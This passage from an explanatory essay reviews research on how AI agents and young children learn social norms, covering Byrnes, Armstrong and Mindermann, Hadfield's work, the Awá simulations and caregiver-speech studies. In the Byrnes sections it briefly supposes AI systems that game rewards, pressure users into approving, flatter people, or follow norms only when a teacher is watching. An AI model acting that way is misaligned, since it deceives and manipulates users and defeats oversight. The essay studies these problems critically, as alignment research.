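Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, makes the point about motivation against Silver and Sutton, who proposed that agents learn from the results of their own actions. In his example, an observer who sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue can learn that he wants ice cream, that people who stand there get it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give the observer a reason to join the queue only if she already wants ice cream.

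Byrnes argues that most people who watch Ahmed come to want to follow the norm themselves, because they have an innate drive to fit in and follow norms for its own sake. That desire is stronger if they admire him, and they may want to do the opposite if they despise him. An agent without the drive would learn the same facts about the queue, but would wait its turn only when pushing in was likely to cause trouble. Suppose that following norms benefits the agent in 95% of situations. It would have no reason to follow them in the other 5%, and a teacher who saw only the 95% would be very pleased with its behaviour.

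This directly challenges the use of long interaction. A machine could extract all the information a child does and still treat it as information about how to get along with people. In Malle and colleagues' terms, it would represent the norm but would not comply for the reason that the community follows and demands it. The robot that Rolf, Crook and Steil propose has a social drive, a need for company, but it could satisfy that need by flattering people.

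Byrnes also objects to the reward that Silver and Sutton would use. A system rewarded for its user's steps could attach her step counter to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for her approval could pressure her into approving. Using feedback to choose the mix of signals does not help if every available mix rewards something dangerous. Even a well-chosen reward may not produce the intended goal, because what a learner comes to want can differ from what its reward system favors. Many people, for example, avoid addictive drugs that would be highly rewarding to their brains.

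He largely exempts language models. A model that learns to predict human text turns what people wrote directly into its own behaviour, so it inherits many human tendencies without any drive to imitate. People do not copy each other so automatically, and in his view neither would the agents that Silver and Sutton describe. He expected this inheritance to weaken in language models as reinforcement learning made up more of their training.

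The point about the queue is sound, because an agent won't come to care about how other people behave just by learning facts about it, however many it learns. The claim that humans have a specific innate social reward has weaker support. Byrnes infers it mainly from the fact that most people care, and he concedes that nobody knows how this part of the brain works. He thinks a suitable reward for a machine probably exists, and he is trying to find it in his own research.

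### One "no" and five explanations

Even if somebody solved the problem of motivation by building a robot that wants whatever its teacher wants, as in an assistance game, the robot would still have to find out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot do so from her behaviour alone, because people make mistakes and their behaviour does not show which actions are mistakes.

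They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π gives what she does in every situation. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how well it serves her goals. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her reasoning, including her biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

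p(R) = π

The robot can observe π and has to work backwards to R.

A household robot reaches for a china cup to clear the table, and its owner says "no". The cup stays where it is, which is worth 0 to her. If she had said nothing, the robot would have picked up the cup and might have dropped it. At least five combinations of goal and error explain what she did. The numbers are invented for illustration.

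| Owner | Her goal | Her errors | What a robot serving this goal would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | Clearing the cup is worth 0.02, breaking it −1 | None; she knows that the robot drops one cup in 20 | Leave the cup alone |
| Nervous | Clearing the cup is worth 0.2, breaking it −1 | She thinks the robot drops every second cup | Show her its record, then clear the cup |
| Perverse | The protective owner's values with the signs reversed | She always picks the option she rates worst | Drop the cup |
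| Reflexive | None | She says "no" to this reach whatever she wants | Anything |
| Self-satisfied | To say exactly what she does say | None | Nothing, since she has all she wants |

For the protective owner, silence is worth 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.031, so "no" is the better choice. For the nervous owner, silence is worth 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.14 at the correct odds, but −0.4 at the odds she believes in, so she also says "no". The perverse owner values silence at 0.031 and "no" at 0, and picks "no" because it is worse.

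More observation would help decide between some of these explanations. If the owner relaxes after seeing the robot carry fifty cups safely, she was probably nervous rather than protective. But an observer could revise the last three explanations to fit anything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so that more observation would add nothing, and show that for every policy and every reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. The proof is one line, which picks a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. They add, from earlier work on corrupted rewards, that whatever the robot then does, its shortfall under some possible goal is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

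Scientists usually solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann find that this does not help when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Once a program can generate the owner's behaviour, it needs only a few more lines to describe the reflexive or the self-satisfied owner. The program for the perverse owner is about as long as the one for the protective owner, because the two differ by a pair of minus signs. In a talk on the result, Armstrong says that the simplest explanations tend to be of the kind "humans are fully rational", which would mean that every decision a person ever made was the best she could have made.

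The proof covers only part of their case. They also argue that the true account of a person's goals and errors is more complicated than these odd ones, since it has to specify, for example, how strongly each bias affects her. They admit that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. If wants and errors actually produce the behaviour, an account of them can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce it. That would weaken the case for the reflexive owner, but it would not rule out the perverse one, whose complexity is always close to that of the true account.

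### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

What the robot lacks is what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A common one is that people tend to choose better options but sometimes slip:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

Here P(a) is the probability that the owner chooses action a, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 50, a protective owner says "no" about 82% of the time, and somebody with the perverse owner's goal says it about 18% of the time. Each "no" therefore favours the protective goal by 4.7 to 1, and five in a row favour it by about 2,300 to 1.

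The same assumption can make the robot confidently wrong. It allows for random slips by the owner, but not for mistakes that consistently go in one direction. If she has the nervous owner's goal, the formula gives less than one chance in a thousand that she would say "no", so the robot will conclude that she cares far more about the cup than she does. Every further "no" will strengthen the error. Designers can add particular biases to the model, such as a tendency to overestimate clumsiness, but they have to know which biases people have.

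A learner could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two calculations differ even though both lead her to call, so someone who could read her algorithm could tell which one she made. But that person would have to know what each part of the algorithm stood for, which is hard in a program and much harder in a brain.

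A more optimistic reply is that ordinary assumptions about people are enough. Nobody who heard the owner say "no" would seriously think she wanted the cup broken, and different listeners would largely agree about what she did want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, take it as proof that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, and see no reason to despair of finding a minimal set. A robot could start by assuming that teachers usually know what they are doing, mostly mean what they say, and care more about cups than about saying particular words. These assumptions would rule out the perverse owner. They would help less in choosing between the protective owner and the nervous one, where human listeners might disagree too.

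A machine might learn these assumptions from human text, which is full of remarks about what people want and where they went wrong. Strictly speaking, though, that text is just more behaviour to observe, and a system that learns to predict the remarks still has to assume they are mostly true. Observation cannot supply that assumption, but in practice it is a modest one to build in.

The result is also less of a problem for learning norms than for learning values. To follow a rule against touching the cup, the robot needs to predict when people will object, and all five owners object on the same occasion. It needs to know the owner's goal when it meets a case the rule doesn't cover, such as a cup about to slide off the table, which the protective owner would want it to grab.

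### What would count against this view

The third premise of the argument about children would fail if recordings of families showed that caregivers respond differently to moral and conventional breaches, and that children who hear more of the difference grasp it earlier. The premise would gain support if children in homes with very little such talk draw the distinction just as early. Neither finding would affect Yudkowsky's argument much, because a lizard would learn nothing from such talk however much of it it heard.

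The claim about machines needs a different test, in which engineers give the same teaching to learners that start with different dispositions. The strong view would be wrong if a system with no social drive and no training on human text came to follow its teacher's norms even when breaking them would benefit it and nobody could find out. Good behavior in front of the teacher would be little evidence against that view, since Byrnes predicts it too.

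Supporters of the view also have to say in advance which dispositions a learner needs. Otherwise they can explain any success by saying the learner must have had the right ones. Yudkowsky gives no list, and Bostrom says only that the human mechanism is probably complicated. Byrnes names two dispositions, empathy and a wish to follow norms for their own sake. A machine that lacked both but still kept its teacher's rules when alone would be evidence against him.

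## The case that norms belong to groups and not to single teachers

A robot with all the dispositions Byrnes asks for could still learn the wrong norms from an unusual teacher. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, imagine a machine that learns to make arrows by watching the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men make their arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long and use only dark feathers. One man makes his 2.3 metres long and uses bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that learned only from him would learn to make his kind of arrow very well, but it would not find out that the others disapprove, however long it trained with him.

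On this view, a norm is a fact about a group, and a single teacher is only a sample of one. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of programs that try to identify norms. It found that no one has yet solved the problem of telling a personal rule from a group's rule by observing only one agent. Programs that count how often people do something tend to identify personal habits as norms when they observe only a few agents. A couple of the studies suggest that probabilistic reasoning could help, but the field has tested little of this properly, and 19 of the 35 studies had no experiment or only a toy example.

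### Asking the community first

In their 2020 chapter, Malle and colleagues propose starting with the community. Their main example is a robot that assists nurses. The designers decide which community the robot will serve and in what role, then collect that community's norms by questioning members, reading training materials and hospital manuals, and interviewing staff. They enter the results in a "Starting Norm Base", a table that assigns a force to an action in a given context. Most cells stay empty because most actions are irrelevant in most contexts.

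The designers then load the table into a program without a body, and people sampled from the community play a "Norm-Learning Game" with it. A player might tell the program that it is at the front desk and has to take Ms Jones her medication. The program proposes a series of actions, and the player corrects them. She can point out that it has mistaken the context, missed a norm (for example, that it needs the chief physician's permission to pick up pain medication), or ranked two norms wrongly, perhaps by going through an open door before announcing itself. The corrections produce a "Refined Norm Base". Further rounds take place in virtual reality, and the physical robot starts work only when the evaluations show that it obeys the norms and users trust it.

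In the game, the robot can learn that an action is forbidden by proposing it, without anyone getting hurt. The program can also compare the players' corrections, point out contradictions and ask for clarification. Having many teachers also offers some protection against bad ones. Malle and colleagues (2019) warn that some people will try to corrupt a learning machine, as users did with the chatbot Tay, and conclude that we have to trust communities to make up for the failings of some teachers.

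Malle and colleagues had not fully tested the method when they published it. The method also requires someone to decide who the community is, and nurses, patients and managers may not want the same things from a robot. The norms also go out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that a machine trained on old children's stories could perpetuate parenting norms that people have since dropped. A norm base would have the same problem if the community stopped correcting it.

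### Norms as what a group punishes

Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, gives a fuller theory of what the group contributes. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that designers should align AI with a society's changing system of norms, and not with preferences or values extracted from people and built in. The theory behind this appears in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*. It explains norms in three steps:

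1. The members of a group share a classification of actions as punishable or not. A court or legislature may announce it, but in a small group it may show only in what people do and say.
2. People who are not themselves the victims take the trouble to punish the actions classified as punishable. Mockery, criticism and refusing to deal with someone all count as punishment.
3. Members can then predict what others will punish, and avoid it out of self-interest. The norm is the stable pattern that results.

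If a household robot opens a lodger's letter and he shouts at it, he is retaliating for a harm to himself. If a visiting neighbour with nothing at stake also objects, and other neighbours would too, the robot has broken a norm. A robot that only ever meets its owner hears her objections but never finds out whether anyone else would object.

Hadfield and colleagues want AI agents to have "normative competence", the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. Even detecting a sanction requires local knowledge. According to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), informal rules for enforcing norms vary substantially between societies, so silence may count as a rebuke in some places but not in others.

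The theory explains where norms come from more convincingly than it explains why a machine would follow them when nobody can punish it, the problem Byrnes raised. Hadfield and colleagues partly anticipate this by borrowing Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined observer who makes a person want to avoid deserving blame, even if nobody would blame her. But an engineer would still have to build that wish into the machine. Groups also sometimes punish people unfairly. The essay limits its proposal to democratic societies and fair punishment, but an agent can't learn what is fair just by observing who gets punished.

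### Why pointless rules matter

Groups punish people for breaking many rules that have no obvious point. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* calls a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, as with a speed limit, and "silly" if it doesn't, as with a dress code. People can care deeply about silly rules. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows, and they keep the arrows warm in smoke, though this seems to serve no practical purpose. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

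Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups to investigate what they gain from such rules. Each group had 100 members, who met in pairs. At each meeting an outsider broke a rule unless the bystander in the pair was a punisher. If the rule was important, the other member gained 1 point when the outsider kept it and lost 1 when he broke it. Silly rules didn't affect her score. Ignoring the small loss from signalling that one will punish, membership was worth an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per meeting with an important rule when 60% of members were punishers, and members did better to leave when fewer than 50% were.

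Members had to estimate the percentage of punishers in their group from what they saw. After meeting two more non-punishers, a member whose experience amounts to 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers will lower her estimate only from 60% to 58%, but one whose experience amounts to 1.2 and 0.8 will drop from 60% to 30% and may leave a group worth staying in. Silly rules help because they give members extra meetings in which to see who punishes, with nothing at stake. When members had little experience and signalling was a small burden, about 75% of groups in which nine meetings in ten concerned silly rules survived for 250 rounds, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When only 40% of members were punishers, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But if members already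 knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were a burden with no benefit.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) looked at learning instead. Groups of eight programs foraged for berries of 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps later and reduced the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. Without rules, the programs never learned to avoid it. In another version, eating the poisonous berry left a program marked, and any program that hit a marked one with a "punishing beam" gained 15 points while the marked one lost 35. The programs learned to punish, and then to avoid the berry. Adding a taboo on one harmless berry made them avoid the poisonous one more reliably, probably because they got more practice at punishing. The group's total score improved only in the middle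 stages of training, partly because each punishment lowered the group's total by 20 points. The 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes more generally that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and follow norms. The result is about how agents learn to keep rules, not how they invent them, since the researchers supplied the taboos, the marks and the reward for punishing in the 2020 experiments.

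Silly rules are especially hard to learn from one teacher. A robot that understands injury could work out that people object to being pushed downstairs, but it couldn't work out from knowledge of archery that feathers have to be dark. The Awá rule and the eccentric man's taste are equally arbitrary, and only other people's reactions distinguish them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a machine that treats all rules alike will expect dress codes to vary as little from place to place as speed limits do. When it can't follow every rule, it will also cut back on important rules as readily as on silly ones.

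### More lessons or more teachers

How much one teacher's peculiarities matter depends on how much people differ. As an illustration, suppose that the household robot has to learn how loudly it may play music late at night, and treat the building's norm as the average of the limits its residents would set, in decibels. Each resident's usual limit differs from that average, with variance B. Her reaction on a given night also differs from her own usual limit, with variance W, because she may be tired or in a good mood. If k residents chosen at random give n lessons each, and the robot averages all the lessons, its expected squared error is

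B/k + W/(kn)

In an invented example, B is 4 and W is 16. A resident's usual limit then typically differs from the average by 2 decibels, and her limit on any one night typically differs from her usual limit by 4 decibels.

| Teachers (k) | Lessons each (n) | B/k | W/(kn) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.016 | 4.016 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
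| 10 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

A hundred lessons from the owner remove nearly all the error caused by her changing moods, but they don't reduce the error caused by how she differs from the rest of the group. Five lessons from each of two teachers leave less error overall than any number of lessons from her alone.

The formula assumes that the robot's teachers are a random sample of the building's residents. Three flatmates who are used to one another's loud music share a bias, and averaging their lessons won't remove it. The formula also leaves out the effort of learning how each teacher behaves. And on Hadfield's account, a norm isn't an average of private tastes. If every resident wouldn't mind music until midnight but complains at eleven because she thinks the others mind, the norm is that music stops at eleven, and a robot that asked all of them about their tastes would get it wrong.

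Having several teachers also helps only if the learner compares them. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, tested this with language models. A small model, the newcomer, answered difficult exam questions alongside two other models. These two shared their reasoning only with models that followed a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol, and replied "No response" if the newcomer broke it. The researchers used 48 arbitrary norms so that the newcomer could not know them from its training text. With only a memory of past discussions, the newcomer rarely followed the norm. When the researchers added a second model to edit its messages to fit the community, the best of four designs followed the norm about 61% of the time.

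Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members habits that nobody enforced. In one case the norm was the lightning bolt, but the learner treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required in every answer too. Designs that used refusals copied fewer of these habits, as Hadfield's theory would predict, but none reliably separated them from the norm. Making the habits burdensome didn't help. When members opened with a sonnet and the newcomer had only 200 words, the strongest editing model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying is burdensome. The norms in this experiment concerned only the form of an answer, so it provides little evidence about rules against harm, which a model would have learned in training.

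### When one teacher is enough

Defenders of the single teacher can reply that other people have been correcting an ordinary adult for decades. For rules that everybody enforces, B may therefore be close to zero. If it were 0.1 instead of 4, a hundred lessons from one teacher would leave an error of 0.26, and spreading them over ten teachers would reduce it only to 0.17.

Malle and colleagues showed 100 people pictures of four everyday scenes and asked whether various actions were required there or, in another condition, forbidden. People accepted 92–93% of the requirements that an earlier group had listed for the scene, and about half of those listed for other scenes. Acceptance of bans ranged from 70% to 82%, whether they had been listed for that scene or another. One adult may therefore be a fairly good guide to what people are supposed to do in a library, but a less reliable one to what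 they mustn't do. The figures don't directly measure how much people disagree, because a careless answer looks the same as a real disagreement.

The reply is strong for norms that a teacher follows in public, but weaker for rules at home, where neighbours can't see whether she lets people put their shoes on the sofa. The robot also can't tell from her lessons which kind of rule it is learning. Many lessons on the same rule let it estimate how much her teaching varies, but to estimate how much she differs from everybody else, it needs a second teacher or some prior knowledge of how people differ.

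Another reply is that a personal assistant should often learn what one person wants. If the robot's task is to play music at the volume its owner likes, her difference from the neighbours is no longer an error. A hundred lessons from her leave an error of only W/n, or 0.16. Averaging ten lessons from her with ten from each of nine neighbours would leave 3.76, because the robot would learn the group's average taste instead of hers.

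This is right for preferences that affect nobody else. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) accepts that people may steer personal AI systems towards their own preferences, as long as the systems can't severely or permanently harm others or stop other people's agents from achieving their goals. Hadfield and colleagues argue that even an assistant with one principal will keep needing norms, because no principal can give complete instructions. They describe a retailer who tells an agent to choose suppliers by price, quality and reliability. A local politician then urges the retailer to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The retailer's instructions don't cover this, so the agent has to judge what other people would think of a firm that complied.

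## How often caregivers talk to children about right and wrong

Children can learn norms from a few people at home only if those people say or do enough for them to learn from. Critics who think the moral stimulus is poor assume that caregivers explain very little, whereas according to Nichols's theory, children need only a few well-aimed objections. Several teams have counted what caregivers say, and their results range from about one utterance in a hundred to one in four, largely because they counted different things.

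### Moral talk in two families

Cole Wright and Bartsch searched the CHILDES transcripts of Abe and Sarah for words such as "good", "wrong" and "mean", and identified 1,333 conversations about moral matters that took place when the children were between two and a half and five. As a share of the children's talk, these conversations were most common between two and a half and three. This is early enough to help them tell moral rules from conventional ones, which children do from about three. The talk may also have been common at that age because the children were already interested.

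Abe and Sarah usually took part in moral talk rather than just listening. They mostly discussed how other people behaved, and they used moral words to ask for and give reasons, to express feelings, and to approve or disapprove. Some of what they heard was presumably an answer to their own questions, so it is hard to treat moral talk as something that only the teacher supplies, and a learner that never asked why would probably hear fewer reasons in the same household.

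The two children shared these habits but differed substantially in their moral sensibilities. With one child per family, nobody can tell whether the differences came from the parents, the children or the days that happened to be recorded. Bartsch (2020), in *Children's everyday moral conversation speaks to the emergence of obligation*, suggests that theories of how people develop a sense of obligation could be extended to cover such differences.

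### Moral words in a million utterances

In *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, Ramezani, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same archive on a much larger scale. They collected 626,407 utterances by caregivers and 384,695 by children aged one to six, all in English, and searched them for about 2,000 words from a dictionary of moral terms. The dictionary is based on Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, authority, loyalty and purity, each with an opposite such as harm or cheating. About 31,000 utterances, or 3%, contained at least one of these words.

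Some of the utterances were false alarms, such as a question about whether the child had liked the fair. The team therefore used a program to group utterances with similar meanings, and asked people to label 1,371 utterances as moral or not and to choose a category. About seven people judged each one. The program then labelled each remaining utterance based on its group and the two most similar utterances that people had judged.

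Ramezani and colleagues found that children talked about care and harm far more than any other moral topic. At age one, these accounted for more than 95% of the children's moral talk. By age six, fairness and cheating had passed 10%, while loyalty and betrayal had not exceeded 2%. Caregivers' talk followed a similar order, but they spoke more about fairness and the children spoke more about cheating. Children also said that something was not fair more often than they said it was fair.

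Care and harm is the most common category in large part because it includes everyday words like "help", "hurt" and "hug". A child who mentions helping to wash a dish counts as talking about care, and most remarks about "degradation" concerned ordinary dirt. The dictionary also misses a great deal, because parents can set a rule with words like "stop" and "mine", or by telling a child "one's enough". Among utterances without any dictionary word, the team's program classified another 200,000 as moral. Adding these would raise the moral share from at most 3% to about 23%. Ramezani and colleagues are cautious about this result, because people had labelled only utterances that contained dictionary words. Still, the percentage of "moral talk" depends on how researchers define it, so any quoted figure should come with the definition.

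### What a model learned from the talk

The same team tested whether a program could learn from this talk to recognise moral content elsewhere. They trained simple statistical models on the utterances, then applied them to tweets, Reddit comments, and a collection of everyday rules of thumb. The first task was to decide whether a text was morally relevant, which random guessing would get right half the time. The second was to pick the moral category from ten options, or five for the Reddit comments, so random guessing would be right 10% or 20% of the time.

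Such a model must start with some representation of what words mean. The team tried representations built from large collections of adult text and others built from CHILDES alone. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on the children's own moral utterances. The control model learned from randomly chosen utterances and used the adult-text representations.

| Test | Control | Word meanings from adult text | Word meanings from CHILDES only |
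|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or not: tweets | 49.9% | 63.4% | 53.5% |
| Moral or not: rules of thumb | 50.7% | 58.5% | 52.1% |
| Moral or not: Reddit | 49.6% | 55.0% | 50.9% |
| Which category: tweets | 10.0% | 30.1% | 13.1% |
| Which category: rules of thumb | 10.0% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Which category: Reddit | 25.8% | 27.7% | 25.3% |

The models that took their word meanings from adult text clearly beat the control on five of the six tests. Those that had only CHILDES never beat it by more than four percentage points, and did no better than the control on the Reddit categories. Ramezani and colleagues' description of their models as blank slates fits only the models that had CHILDES alone. The better models started with information from adult writing about which words resemble one another, and CHILDES added some information about which of those words are moral.

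The method was weak. Models of the same kind scored only 65% on the "moral or not" task when trained directly on the tweets and 61% when trained directly on the rules of thumb, so a better method might get more out of the same conversations.

Even a higher score would be little evidence that a model had learned norms. To pass, a model has to recognise that a sentence about stealing honey concerns cheating, but it doesn't have to work out who may take the honey or refrain from taking it. People had also labelled the moral utterances in the training data, and no child gets that help.

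### Prohibitions per hour

Counting corrections measures teaching better than counting words does. In *The Early Catastrophe* (American Federation of Teachers, 2003), Betty Hart and Todd Risley describe 42 Kansas families they observed for an hour a month until the child turned three. The average child heard five prohibitions an hour in professional families, seven in working-class families and eleven in families on welfare. Children in the same three groups heard 32, 12 and 5 encouraging remarks an hour. Because professional parents also talked far more, prohibitions made up about 1% of what they said to their children, compared with 2% in working-class families and 6% in families on welfare.

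At the hourly rates Hart and Risley recorded, a child would take about three to eight months to hear as many utterances as Ramezani's whole caregiver collection contains, leaving aside that the collection excludes repeats. A model that learned little from CHILDES therefore had much less to learn from than a five-year-old has had.

The evidence for class differences is much weaker than the evidence for the general level. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months* points out that this was a convenience sample with only six families on welfare, and that one recorded hour a month may not represent life at home. All six of those families were African American, compared with one of the 13 professional families, so the study can't separate the effects of income from those of community. Hart and Risley had also chosen families who seemed unlikely to move, for example because they owned a home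 and had a telephone.

The public argument has been about Hart and Risley's estimate that poor children hear 30 million fewer words by the age of four. *Reexamining the Verbal Environments of Children From Different Socioeconomic Backgrounds* (Sperry, Sperry and Miller, 2019) checked this estimate against home observations of 42 children in five American communities. *Language Does Matter* (2018), their reply to critics, reports that caregivers in low-income Black families in one of these communities addressed 1,838 words an hour to their children. Hart and Risley's figure for families on welfare was 616, but it came from only six families and may be unrepresentative. Their figure for prohibitions in those families may be unrepresentative too, but Sperry and colleagues did not count prohibitions.

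Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues defend the original finding in *Language Matters* (2019). They object that the new study had no group as highly educated as Hart and Risley's professionals, and that it gave too much weight to speech that children overhear. They argue that toddlers learn few words from overheard speech because they have to stop what they are doing and follow a conversation between other people.

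They are probably right about vocabulary, but the point may not apply to norms. A toddler who sees his brother lose a toy for hitting can learn something without understanding much of what their mother says. Sperry and colleagues also counted speech from everyone in the family, which suits this purpose better, because a count limited to what one parent says to one child leaves out objections from grandparents and siblings, and everything the child sees happen to somebody else.

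Broader definitions give much higher rates. For *An Observational Study of Mothers' Commands and Their Young Children's Responses*, Bailey watched 15 mothers at home with their firstborn children, who were about 14 months old, and heard a command roughly every two minutes. Most of the commands told the child to do something. According to Child Trends' *Mothers' Social Regulatory Language to Young Children in Family Settings* (1994), a quarter of what British mothers said to their children served to regulate social conduct, and two-year-olds heard more of this than four- and five-year-olds did.

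Parents who use few prohibitions may still teach many norms. *Function and Content of Maternal Demands* (1995) reports on 70 mothers of children between one and a half and three and a half. The mothers with an "authoritative" approach, psychologists' term for firm but responsive parenting, avoided controlling the child and concentrated on asking for competent behaviour. They may have said "carry your plate to the sink" where other mothers said "don't leave that there".

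### How mothers respond to different misdeeds

These rates combine harm to others with other misbehaviour, such as spilling milk. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, separated them. The study visited 26 families in the western United States for two and a half hours at a time, when the child was 14, 19 and 24 months old. An observer filmed the child and logged every time the mother tried to stop the child or criticised what the child had done. Coders then sorted 1,861 of these situations into three types: harm to others, such as biting; danger to the child, such as climbing on furniture; and inconvenience, such as spilling food.

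| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of situations | 6.4% | 37.6% | 56.0% |
| Situations per hour | 0.67 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Share of the mother's commands that were direct ("Don't hit") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Share of the mother's interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Mother softened her response when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
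| Mother compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7.0% | 10.3% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

The mothers were firmest about harm to others, although the dangers to the child were physically more serious on average. When they explained their objections, they mentioned the victim being hurt in 63% of cases of harm to others, and the child getting hurt in 44% of cases of danger. An infant therefore gets some evidence that biting is a different kind of offence from spilling well before he can discuss it.

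This is evidence against the premise that caregivers do nothing to mark moral distinctions, at least in these families. It doesn't settle Dwyer's example of hitting and table manners, because breaches of convention made up only about 2% of what the observers logged, and Dahl left them out of the analysis. The counts also aren't evidence about the trolley cases, because toddlers rarely face such choices.

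The figures also show why a learner can't judge a rule's importance by how often it comes up. Mothers rated requests not to hurt others as the most important, at 3.76 on a scale from 1 to 4, but these were the rarest of the three types. More than half the corrections were about inconvenience, and many of those presumably reflected what one mother could tolerate at the time.

The child also has to work out why his mother stepped in, and adults find that hard. After each visit, Dahl's observers noted from the video every situation in which they had any doubt about the mother's reason. These typically made up 30–40% of the total, and the observers had to telephone her to ask.

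Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang (2000), in *Mothers' Conceptions of Everyday Rules for Young Toddlers*, asked mothers about their rules. Rules for toddlers mostly concerned safety, property and the treatment of other people, and rules about conventions became more common as the children grew. Mothers gave moral reasons for rules about other people and cited danger as the reason for rules about safety. Gralinski and Kopp had earlier also relied on mothers' reports, for children from 13 months to four years. Such interviews show which rules mothers have in mind, but a mother may firmly hold a rule that she rarely needs to state.

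### An estimate for one year

Dahl's counts allow a rough estimate of how much correction a child gets between his first and second birthdays. The 72 visits lasted 180 hours, so mothers intervened 1,861 ÷ 180 = 10.3 times an hour. Hart and Risley assumed that a child is awake for about 100 hours a week, or 5,200 hours a year, which would give

10.3 × 5,200 ≈ 54,000 interventions a year

That is close to their figure of 57,000 prohibitions for families on welfare and about twice their 26,000 for professional families, although most of Dahl's parents had degrees. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Dahl included distractions and physical restraint.

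The assumption of 5,200 hours is too high for this purpose. One-year-olds nap, and many spend part of the week away from their mothers. Dahl's visits also included a mealtime and an older sibling, which probably gave the children more to fight over than usual. The next table therefore adds two lower assumptions about how many hours a day the child spends in situations like those Dahl filmed.

| Number per year | 4 hours a day | 10 hours a day | 5,200 hours a year |
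|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 15,000 | 38,000 | 54,000 |
| Interventions over harm to others | 970 | 2,400 | 3,500 |
| Harm cases in which the mother mentions the victim being hurt | 250 | 630 | 900 |
| Harm cases in which the mother states a general rule ("We don't hit") | 40 | 110 | 160 |

The last two rows assume that mothers explained themselves in 41% of harm cases, their average across all types. Of those explained cases, 63% mentioned the harm and 11% included a general rule. The bottom row is very rough because it implies only about five such statements in 180 hours.

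Chance alone would make the number of harm cases uncertain by nearly a fifth either way. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases cluster in particular families, and five of the 26 infants had none. Observers probably also missed some interventions, since their training ended once they could log 80% of what the main observer logged. Some mothers may have been more patient or stricter than usual in front of a camera.

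Abe's and Sarah's transcripts allow a rough comparison with older children. They contain 1,333 moral conversations, or about 267 per child per year. Lieven and Behrens estimate that most longitudinal corpora capture 1–2% of a child's talk. If that is true of these transcripts, each child had between 13,000 and 27,000 moral conversations a year, or roughly 37 to 73 a day. This is far more than the number of corrections over harm, partly because the count includes praise, questions and remarks about other people.

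### Whether that is enough

For telling one kind of offence from another, even the lowest estimate is probably sufficient. Suppose a child attends only to whether his mother's commands are direct. A direct command is slightly more likely after harm than after inconvenience (90.2% against 72.7%), so each one favours "this is like the other harm cases" by only 1.24 to 1. An indirect command, such as "Let's not do that", favours inconvenience by 2.8 to 1. After 32 commands about biting and hitting, of which 29 were direct, the odds would be

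1.24²⁹ ÷ 2.8³ ≈ 24 to 1

in favour of harm. At 970 harm cases a year and one command in each, that would take about twelve days. The child would also have his mother's grip, her reasons and her refusal to give in to go on.

This calculation assumes that he notices the difference between the two kinds of command, that each command is independent evidence, and that he already treats biting and hitting as the same sort of act. The last assumption matters most, because a learner that treated every act as unrelated would need separate evidence for pinching and for throwing blocks at the cat.

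If a mother states an explicit rule such as "We don't hit" once every 33 hours, her child has to infer the scope of most rules from single objections, as Nichols supposes. The child has better evidence that somebody other than the victim objects. In Dahl's study, 60% of the harm was to siblings and pets, so the mother was often defending someone else, as Hadfield's account of norms requires. But the child would learn little from her about whether people outside the family agree.

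### Families elsewhere

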